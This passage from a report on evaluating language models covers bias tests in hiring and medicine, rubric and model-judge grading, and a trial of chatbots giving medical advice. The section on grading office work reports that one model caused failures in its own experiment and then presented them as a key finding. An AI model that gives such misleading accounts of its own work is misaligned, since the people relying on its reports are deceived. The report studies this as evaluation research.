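If 50 pairs had favoured each group, the statistic would be zero, but the model might still discriminate, for example by favouring women for nursing jobs and men for engineering jobs. If identical prompts gave different decisions in only 3% of pairs in the rerun baseline, about 30 discordant pairs would be expected by chance, and 100 would suggest that names were affecting decisions in both directions. The tester could then look at each occupation separately. If identical prompts differed in 10% of pairs,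 chance alone could account for all 100 discordant pairs.

### Hiring decisions in realistic prompts

Earlier studies found that a simple instruction not to discriminate could remove most racial and gender bias from language models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks tested whether such an instruction still worked when the prompt looked more like one a company would use. They used real résumés from information technology, with names that signalled whether the candidate was Black or White and a man or a woman. The model acted as a screening agent and decided whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and the researchers averaged the results over the four.

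In the simple version, bias was close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates over White ones by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details. The largest change was in Mistral Small 24B, an open model, whose gap rose from 2 points to 11. Gender gaps followed a similar pattern but were generally smaller.

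When the three commercial models had to write out their reasoning first, the racial gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%, a test that used the older Claude model instead of the newer one. A company could therefore test a prompt, find no bias, and introduce bias later by making its hiring more selective.

Whenever bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but the bias remained at a similar size after they removed that language. They do not establish the cause.

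Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. The researchers examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographic details, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender. Comparing decisions across a matched pair can reveal such an influence without relying on the model's explanations.

These results are good evidence that a matched test should use the exact prompt a company plans to use. They are weaker evidence about the amount of bias in actual hiring, because the prompts generally had no detailed job description, the study compared only two racial groups and two genders, and companies now have newer models to choose from. Chance also probably contributed to the highest figures, up to 12 points in the main results and 15 for individual instructions, because they are the extremes of many combinations. Karvonen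 and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations in the prompts and found biases of only 1–2%.

### Names and colleges as signals

Karvonen and Marks also removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to signal a Black candidate, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. They matched the colleges roughly by region and academic standing, and the models still favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. But colleges also differ in prestige and in the fields of study associated with them, so the preference might not be about race.

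To investigate, the researchers changed how the models processed race. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for texts about Black and White people to find a direction associated with race. They then shifted the activations to the midpoint along that direction while the models screened résumés. This greatly reduced the preference for the historically Black colleges, even though the direction came from separate texts that did not rely on college names.

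That makes race a more likely explanation, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the texts signalled race partly through names. Names can also suggest class and age, so the direction could contain some of that information. An easier precaution is to use many names for each group, varying the class and age they suggest, and check whether the gap persists across them. A tester can also state the attribute directly in a separate experiment. If names, statements and affiliations all shift the decision the same way, the shared attribute is the most likely cause. And if an employer's model rejects people because their names sound working-class, the test has still found a problem, even if the tester mistakenly attributes it to race.

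In the four open models, the same intervention also reduced the gaps that appeared with names, usually to under 1 point and always to below 2.5. It lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The intervention requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a commercial model over the internet cannot apply it.

### Patient identity in emergency cases

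The largest matched test in medicine is a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Omar and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers made 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency department cases, changing the patient's background but keeping the clinical details the same. Nine models then recommended how urgently to treat the patient, which tests to order, how to treat the condition and whether to assess the patient's mental health. They gave more than 1.7 million recommendations, about six from each model for each version of a case.

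With 32 versions of each case, counting every case in which any recommendation changed would be misleading. Suppose a model gives one recommendation in 95% of runs and another in 5%, whatever the patient's identity. All 32 versions would get the same recommendation only about 19% of the time (0.95³²). Themis's causal score would count the other 81% or so of cases as discrimination, even though identity had no effect. Comparing the rate of each recommendation between groups avoids this problem.

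*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that all nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often recommended no further testing for low-income patients. These differences remained after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper also reports that the models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups as for other groups.

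The practical importance of that ratio depends on the underlying rate, since a rise from 1% to 6.5% and a rise from 10% to 65% both give a ratio of 6.5. Sources also differ on how often the models changed their recommendations. Mount Sinai uses "occasionally", while UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary for clinicians, uses "often".

The income result is the easiest to interpret as unfair, since a patient's income does not change which scan would help diagnose an illness. Differences linked to homelessness are harder to judge, because a doctor may have good reason to keep a patient in hospital if they have nowhere else to recover. A tester therefore needs medical guidelines or clinicians' judgment to decide which differences are justified. According to *AI health literacy*, neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found.

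Instructions to avoid bias were only partly effective. UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the hiring results, where the effect of such instructions depended on the rest of the prompt.

The direction of bias also varies between models and tasks. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models for bias related to patients' sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. Qwen recommended transfers more often for uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. When the models wrote cases for medical students, Baichuan was more likely than the other two to under-represent ethnic minorities. A hospital therefore can't assume that one model's results will hold for another, or that a model fair in diagnosis will be fair in treatment.

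### Comparing free-text answers

Interview decisions and recommended scans are easy to count, but the counts leave out tone and detail. Some tools therefore compare whole replies.

METAL, the framework that came before LLMorph, tested for unequal treatment by comparing the wording of a model's replies. It sent a question once as it was and once with an introduction such as "A gay person asks you the following question". It counted the model as fair only if the replies were identical or one contained the other, so harmless rewording could cause a false alarm.

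*Meta-Fair* (Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues, 2025) uses language models both to write the matched prompts and to judge the replies. It has 14 rules for building and comparing pairs. Some compare open answers, such as the key skills of an engineer and of a Catholic engineer. Others restrict the answer to make comparison easier. In one, the model rates the reliability of a homeless person and of a landlord as sources of information from 1 to 5. In another, it ranks nine leadership styles for a gay leader and then for a lesbian leader.

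One rule checks a free-text answer with a yes-or-no question. For example, the tester asks the model which qualities make a good bisexual software developer, then shows the model its own answer and asks whether it would also suit the same question with "bisexual" removed. A "no" suggests that the model has a different standard for bisexual developers than for developers in general.

Romero-Arjona and colleagues ran the system on 12 models. It flagged 29% of 36,800 runs as biased, including some from every model. People labelled a sample of 670 cases and judged about 92% of the flagged ones to be biased. If this held for all the runs, about 27% would be truly biased. Because the prompts were meant to expose bias, this rate does not measure how often ordinary users encounter it.

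The model judges were better at recognising bias when they saw both replies than when they saw one at a time. Their best score was 0.79, where 1 means they found every biased case and raised no false alarms. Variation between runs affected some rules much more than others, so a tester should measure the rerun baseline separately for each rule. Removing the identity words from the replies before the judge reads them would also help, because the judge may have biases of its own.

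Testers can use a similar design to measure political even-handedness. They might request one essay in favour of stricter immigration rules and another in favour of looser rules, then compare how readily the model writes each one, how good the arguments are and how many caveats it adds. These prompts are less strictly matched than a pair of résumés because they request different content. If the evidence for one position is stronger, an honest model may write a more persuasive essay for it. A gap on a single topic is therefore hard to interpret, but a gap in the same direction across many topics is better evidence of a political lean.

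### When different treatment is right

Some differences between responses to matched prompts are appropriate, though matched tests usually treat any difference as a fault. A doctor should consider a pregnancy test for a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain, but not for a man with the same symptoms. Meta-Fair includes a question about team-building activities at a Muslim-owned company. Leaving a wine tasting out of the suggestions would be considerate, but a strict comparison could count the omission as bias.

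*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) argues that fairness research has largely neglected this. It reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating all groups the same. A model that ignored race and sex could get a perfect score on those 32.

Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 questions to test whether models recognise when groups should be treated differently. Only half of the questions in each set call for different treatment. Some questions are factual. Under American law, for instance, a shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an employee wear a baseball cap but may have to accommodate a hijab. Others depend on values, such as which stereotypes are more harmful, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets whose values they accept.

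They use two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. To get contextual awareness, they add the number of those correct answers to the number of questions on which the model made a distinction where none was called for, then divide the number of correct answers by that total. If a model picks the right group on 700 of 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and makes a distinction on 300 of 1,000 questions that don't, both scores are 0.7. The second score is necessary because a model that always makes a distinction could get a perfect difference awareness score.

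Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures, where guessing would give about 0.33. Across the ten models tested, the more capable ones had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Instructions to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse. Given such instructions, some models that had correctly answered that women were over-represented in an occupation switched to saying that neither sex was.

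This is a strong objection to counting every difference as unfair, but matched prompts are still a valid way to find differences. The tester can decide before the test whether the attribute should matter, and in which direction. For a software job, the applicant's race should not affect the decision. For a medical case, clinicians can write the correct recommendation for each version, and the tester can check whether the model makes more mistakes for one group than another. The eight question sets do not cover medical reasons for treating groups differently, so they can't replace this work.

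### Do artificial tests predict behaviour in use?

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate the reliability of homeless people, so a model's answer may be weak evidence of how it treats anyone in practice. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) called such questions "trick tests" in *Bias in Language Models* and checked whether the answers predict bias in more realistic tasks. They studied associations between gender and 40 occupations in seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families.

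In one artificial test, the researchers gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and measured whether male or female words were more likely to come next. In another, they asked it who "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about a physician and a secretary. For the realistic tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about children who grew up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary customers, and short texts for people learning English. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts for each task and occupation and counted how many were about men and women. They measured bias in three ways: agreement with stereotypes, distance from an even split, and overall preference for one gender.

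The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 was the least biased of the three Llama models on all three artificial tests, but in only two of the nine combinations of a realistic task and a measure. A model picked at random from the three would have been the least biased in three combinations on average. Results for the Flan-PaLM models were similar.

The study is small, and its models are now very old. It also tested which gender a model associates with a job, whereas a matched application tests the model's decision, which is closer to what an employer cares about. Its results therefore don't show that matched tests fail to predict discrimination in use. Karvonen and Marks provide more direct evidence on whether they do. They kept the matched design and found that adding a few realistic details could turn almost no bias into a gap of 11 points.

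Lum and colleagues found that results conflicted even among the three realistic tasks, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write stereotyped customer profiles. They recommend a separate test for each use. This takes more work than running one standard benchmark, but much of the work is in writing the template, and a company with a working prompt already has most of that. Artificial tests are still useful as a quick first search because a clear failure identifies something to investigate in the real system, but a pass is weak evidence that the system is fair.

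## Grading open-ended answers

Interview decisions are easy to count, but a page of medical advice needs a grader who can judge its quality, as do most of the explanations, plans and drafts that people ask chatbots for.

Researchers first evaluated open-ended answers without a grader, using word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. These scores were designed for translations and summaries, and they count the words and phrases that a reply shares with a reference text. They work badly on advice. If the reference is "You should see a doctor today", the dangerous reply "You should not see a doctor today" would score higher than "Get medical help this afternoon", because the first contains every word of the reference and the second contains none.

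The most direct way to grade open-ended answers is to have experts read each one. Experts can notice faults that nobody anticipated, but they are expensive and often disagree. A rubric, or written list of criteria, makes grades more consistent because every grader checks the same things. But if the rubric omits something important, even careful grading will miss it. A model judge is a language model that grades answers. It costs little and can grade thousands of answers overnight, but it also makes mistakes.

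Large tests now usually combine these methods, with experts writing the rubric and a model applying it, mainly because grading every answer by hand would take experts too long. At five minutes per answer, a physician would need 2,200 hours to grade 1,100 answers from each of 24 systems, roughly the scale of one medical test from 2026.

### HealthBench

In 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a well-known test that uses rubrics to grade health advice. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Arora and colleagues explain in *HealthBench* (2025) that physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, so a question about a child's fever and a request to summarise clinical notes have different rubrics. The test has 48,562 distinct criteria.

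Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Positive points are for things a good reply should do, and negative points are for things it should not do. A model judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and the reply and decides whether the reply meets each criterion. The score is then

score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available).

Suppose a user writes, "I've had a bad headache since this morning. Should I see a doctor?" An invented reply might be: "Most headaches pass. Take paracetamol, but no more than the packet allows. If it helps, the cause isn't serious. Go to an emergency department if the pain came on suddenly and is the worst you've had, or if you have a fever and a stiff neck." An invented rubric might grade it like this:

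| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says which warning signs call for emergency care | 10 | yes |
| Asks about other symptoms or medical history | 7 | no |
| Suggests a common painkiller and mentions the dose limit | 4 | yes |
| Uses plain language | 3 | yes |
| Claims that relief from a painkiller rules out a serious cause | −8 | yes |

The reply earns 10 + 4 + 3 − 8 = 9 points out of a possible 24, or 38%. Without the false claim about painkillers, it would score 71%. A reply that only suggested paracetamol, with the dose limit, would score 29%. It would contain no false statement but would leave out the warning signs. Whether it should rank below the 38% reply depends on how bad the false claim is, which the rubric's author decided by choosing −8.

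Arora and colleagues checked the judge on 34 criteria that physicians had agreed were especially important. Physicians marked whether replies met the criteria, and the researchers compared those marks with the judge's. They used macro F1, which averages how well a grader identifies the criteria that a reply meets and those it fails. A perfect grader scores 1, and one that guesses scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1, the judge, scored about 0.71. Individual physicians, measured against their colleagues, did no better than that in most of the test's seven themes.

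So the judge could replace a typical physician in grading those 34 criteria, partly because physicians agreed with each other only moderately. The comparison did not cover the thousands of criteria written for single conversations, many of which are more technical.

When HealthBench launched, OpenAI's o3 scored 60% and its older GPT-4o scored 32%. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that performance fell by a third when only the worst of several replies to each conversation was counted. Models remained weak at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. These scores are too old to help in choosing between the models of late 2026. A successor, *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks and colleagues, 2026), uses real chats with clinicians, whereas many of the original conversations were synthetic.

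### NOHARM and harm by omission

A total score does not show whether following a model's advice could hurt someone. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test that measures this directly. The details below come from the paper's 2026 revision.

The researchers started with 4,356 written consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist about a patient. They selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists judged should not affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks. The variants serve as metamorphic tests, like those described earlier.

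To build the rubrics, the researchers asked eight language models for both good and bad recommendations on every case. They merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, such as ordering a particular blood test. Three physicians then rated each action without seeing one another's ratings, for a total of 12,747 ratings. At least two of the three were specialists. The scale runs from 1 to 9:

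| Rating | Meaning | What counts as an error |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7 | The doctor should do this | Leaving it out: severe, moderate or mild harm |
| 6, 5, 4 | Uncertain | Nothing |
| 3, 2, 1 | The doctor should not do this | Recommending it: mild, moderate or severe harm |

An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe. If they weren't unanimous, the researchers moved it down a level.

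Across 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering, the recommendations had the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a test that looked only for bad advice would have missed most of them. A control that recommended nothing had more potential for harm than any of the models.

The worst system's figure of 24.6% does not mean that a quarter of its patients would be hurt, because that would require a doctor to treat the advice as complete and add nothing to it. The model judge was also very strict about omissions, and often counted an action as missing if a reply implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The requirement for unanimity, however, lowers the figure by removing errors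 that two out of three physicians considered severe.

The four clinical tools did better than the general models. Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks*. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that either kind of product is safer without checking what the test graded.

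Rubric tests can leak into training data just as answer keys can. The researchers published 30% of the cases and kept the rest private. They then deliberately built two systems that cheated: one had the published answers in its prompt, and the other was trained on them. Both scored nearly perfectly on the published cases and clearly worse on the private ones. None of the evaluated models showed that pattern.

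### How harm and average quality rank models differently

The main NOHARM score combines two measures. Precision is the share of a model's recommendations that the physicians rated appropriate. Recall is the share of the appropriate actions that the model recommended. The combined score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Both shares are weighted by severity. Mild errors have a weight of 1, moderate errors 8 and severe errors 24.

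The weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose a case has seven appropriate actions, and omission would be severe for one of them, moderate for two, and mild for the other four. The total weight is 24 + 16 + 4 = 44.

| | Actions covered | Plain recall | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | the severe one and one moderate one | 2/7 = 29% | 32/44 = 73% |
| Model B | everything except the severe one | 6/7 = 86% | 20/44 = 45% |

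The researchers tried many sets of weights and chose the lowest ones in a region where the ranking of models was stable, so small changes to the weights should not alter the ranking. They did not ask physicians whether a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one, and a patient or a hospital could reasonably want different weights.

Even a weighted average can hide rare but severe failures. Suppose one model scores 0.70 on each of 100 cases and never omits a critical action, while another scores 0.85 on 90 cases and 0.30 on the ten where it omits one. The second model has the better average, 0.795, but could cause severe harm in 10% of cases. Anyone choosing between them needs to see both the average and the rate of critical omissions.

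*IatroBench* (2026) found real reversals by scoring the two kinds of harm separately. Higher numbers mean more harm.

| Model | Harm by omission | Harm by commission |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.13 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.28 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 gave the least harmful advice of these four models but left out more than Mistral Large did. Training a model only to avoid bad advice could make it worse overall, because the easiest way to avoid saying anything dangerous is to say less.

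### Physicians on the same test

*First, do NOHARM* also includes a randomised experiment with 101 physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with a chat window connected to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. The same model judge scored their plans using the same rubrics.

Physicians did better with AI assistance than without it, but they still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone. Those who used the assistant sent it an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left out appropriate recommendations it made. If they had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, their scores would have risen above GPT-5.4's.

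The rubric gives higher scores to written plans that cover everything, and a busy physician may not write down advice that seems obvious, so the scores don't show that the models are better doctors. The instructions did ask for a complete plan, but the researchers acknowledge that physicians may not see some of the counselling and follow-up as their job. The finding about omitted recommendations is more useful, because it shows that even physicians can have good advice on the screen and not use it.

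### Biases of model judges

A model judge is a measuring instrument, and testers need to know its errors before they rely on it. Three biases matter most.

A judge comparing two replies may favour one because of its position. Testers can correct for this by running every comparison in both orders. Suppose that over 100 pairs, model A wins in both orders 45 times, model B wins in both orders 35 times, and the judge picks whichever reply comes first in the other 20. A tester who always put A first would report 65 wins to 35. A tester who ran both orders and counted inconsistent verdicts as ties would report 45 wins to 35, with 20 ties.

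Judges may also favour long replies. Rubrics can add to this bias, because a longer reply has more chances to mention the right thing. NOHARM counteracts it with weighted precision, which falls when a reply is padded with bad recommendations. When the researchers also added a penalty for length, the ranking of models hardly changed. But the prompt in that check asked for about 200 words, so the replies probably varied less in length than they would in ordinary use.

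The third bias is a judge's preference for its own output, or for a style like its own. HealthBench is open to this objection because an OpenAI model graded OpenAI's models. IatroBench is too, because its main scores come from an Opus judge, and Claude Opus had the least harm by omission of the six models tested. That ranking may well be right, but a judge from another company would make it more convincing. NOHARM compared judges from different companies and found that Claude and Gemini judges still gave OpenAI's models the highest ratings, which self-preference can't explain.

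Using several judges can make grading more accurate. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models to grade medical replies on several kinds of harm. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% when they all make the same errors. Models that learned from similar text probably share some biases, such as favoring confident prose, so the real benefit is likely somewhere in between.

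NOHARM offers some indirect evidence that combining models from different companies is worthwhile. When one model reviewed and revised another's recommendations, the final answers scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average than when a model reviewed its own. The choice of final reviewer made a larger difference, and some teams scored lower than their best member did alone.

### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

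If a judge passes or fails each answer, a tester can correct the pass rate for the judge's mistakes. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect medical test.

The tester first needs a sample of answers that experts have graded. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. If p is the true pass rate, the judge passes a share p × sensitivity of all answers correctly and a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) wrongly. The observed pass rate is the sum of the two:

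observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If the judge passes 80% of a model's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70, the estimated share of good answers is p = (0.80 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. Out of 100 answers, the judge passes about 73 of the 77 good ones and 7 of the 23 bad ones. The 4 good answers it fails partly offset the 7 bad ones it passes, so its pass rate is only about three points too high despite its leniency.

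The accuracy of the correction depends on the estimates used to compute it. If the tester measured specificity on 30 bad answers, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.54 to 0.86, and the corrected pass rate could be anything from 69% to 82%. The uncertainty is greater for good models because they produce few bad answers for experts to grade. Adding answers from weaker models makes the sample larger, but their mistakes may be easier for the judge to detect.

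When two models are compared and the judge makes errors at the same rates for both, their ranking stays the same but the gap between their reported scores shrinks. With the figures above, a true difference of 10 points would look like 6.5. But suppose the judge is from the same family as one of the models and catches only half of that model's bad answers, compared with 70% of the other model's. If both models have a true pass rate of 77%, the judge will report about 85% for the related model and 80% for the other. To remove that false lead, the tester has to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

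Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on 90% of items and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.80. In NOHARM, kappa was 0.804 between the model judge and the physicians, and 0.784 between the physicians themselves. The comparison used 1,410 labels for whether a reply had recommended a given action. This agreement is strong evidence that the judge read the replies correctly, but it doesn't show whether the rubric listed the right actions, which depends on the panel.

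### Grading office work

Graders using medical rubrics mostly check whether a reply contains a particular recommendation. Criteria for a good chart or a sensible research plan are harder to write, and model judges are less trustworthy when grading such work.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The October test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the rubric items on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

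Hong and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria and failed the ones that mattered. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do. Its report could still get a decent score on a rubric with separate items for running the experiment, reporting the results and writing clearly, even though its main conclusion was wrong. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if an employee had submitted it.

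The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on work that needed judgement. The researchers had already removed one task, which was to make a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first attempt.

In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard either. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. A high rank on that index is therefore weak evidence that a model can do this kind of work without help.

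### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgement by asking them which of two proposals for AI safety research was better and comparing their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers.

Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and the test can't reliably rank the models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the top models on general tests of agents.

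A judge this weak is almost useless for grading, even with a correction. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.60, the formula's denominator would be 0.20, so an uncertainty of 3 points in the observed pass rate would become 15 points in the corrected one.

The models may be able to do better than this. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how closely each proposal fitted it. A commenter on *TASTE* at the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had made much effort. The commenter estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal and noted that Fable 5 wrote very little before answering.

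Results look quite different when an experiment decides the score. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model under test chose experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Sherburn compared the computing power each model needed with that used in the best attempt by a human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

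TasteVal and TASTE measure different skills, so the two results are compatible. A model in TasteVal can try an idea, see it fail and try another, while in TASTE it has to predict which idea is better and is judged only against other people's opinions. When a tester can score work by its outcome, doing so seems much safer than asking a model for its opinion.

### When experts disagree

The experts in TASTE also started without a clear standard, and their estimated agreement before discussion was 53%. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% among preferences the experts held with strong confidence. It reached 77% only when Baig and colleagues also limited the test to pairs whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

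Some disagreements were trivial, such as one person misreading a proposal, and discussion could fix them. Others were about whether a technique would work, which discussion couldn't settle. Researchers who agreed may still have been wrong. The filtering also means that the 77% describes unusually clear cases, so agreement on an ordinary pair of proposals would probably be lower.

NOHARM's physicians seem to have agreed far more, with 95.5% of their ratings "concordant", meaning within a spread of three points on the nine-point scale. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 for one action count as concordant, although they mean that leaving it out would cause mild, moderate and severe harm respectively. The physicians therefore agreed more on what a doctor should do than on how much it mattered. The figure falls to 84% under a stricter measure, which requires at least two identical ratings and a third no more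 than a point away.

Most of the specialists also worked in academic medical centres. A doctor in a remote clinic, where patients must travel a day for a scan, might reasonably rate some actions differently. A high score on such a rubric means that a reply matches the panel's practice, which is a good standard where medical evidence is strong but less certain otherwise.

A tester can leave out contested items, as NOHARM largely does by attaching no harm to actions rated 4 to 6. The remaining grades are more reliable, but they don't cover the questions that divide doctors, which patients also ask. For these questions, the tester can use a rubric that rewards a reply for explaining the disagreement instead of picking the majority's side. The tester can also keep each expert's grade and report the spread. Reporting that two out of three cardiologists would pass a reply is more informative than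 reporting only that it passed.

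## Experiments with the public seeking medical advice

A rubric grades the advice a model writes, but someone with a headache also has to describe the headache well enough to get good advice, and then decide whether to follow it. Members of the public may not know which symptoms are worth mentioning, and even physicians in the NOHARM experiment often left out good recommendations that were on their screens.

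A randomised experiment can test the person and the model together. Researchers give people a medical problem, randomly choose who gets a chatbot, and score each person's decision. Random assignment should make the groups similar in age, education and medical knowledge, so a clear difference in their decisions is probably due to the chatbot. To find out whether a chatbot helps, researchers need a group without one, because people already have search engines and their own judgement.

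### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which was run at the University of Oxford. Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions each scenario might involve. The researchers combined the four lists into one answer key.

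The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. Each included more about the patient's lifestyle and medical history than participants needed to solve it, so they had to work out which details mattered.

Between August and October 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person completed up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose an action and named all the conditions they thought relevant. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the answer key.

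When the models received the whole scenario and answered without a user, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%.

The control group was significantly better at naming conditions. Its odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). At that ratio, if a third of the model users named a relevant condition, about 47% of the control group would. The analysis treated each person's two responses as independent, which they may not be. Even if the second response added no information, the interval would only widen to about 1.3 to 2.3.

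The differences in chosen action between the control group and the others were not statistically significant. On their website, Bean and colleagues say that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care, because the chatbots neither clearly helped nor clearly harmed that decision, which probably matters more to the patient. People in all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

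### Where the information was lost

The researchers also checked how often a relevant condition came up while people were talking to the models.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user | Chose the right action alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when tested alone and in about 69% of conversations with users, but users named one in less than 35% of their final answers. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

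The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. The scoring rule probably exaggerates the loss somewhat, because a longer list is more likely to contain a correct condition. This doesn't affect the results for the chosen action, since everyone could pick only one.

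To see how the first loss happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information needed to identify the condition. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. With only 30 conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

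Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the problem could be related to stress, which limited what the model could suggest. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. Some users noticed a mistake and steered the conversation away from it.

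### Exam questions and simulated users

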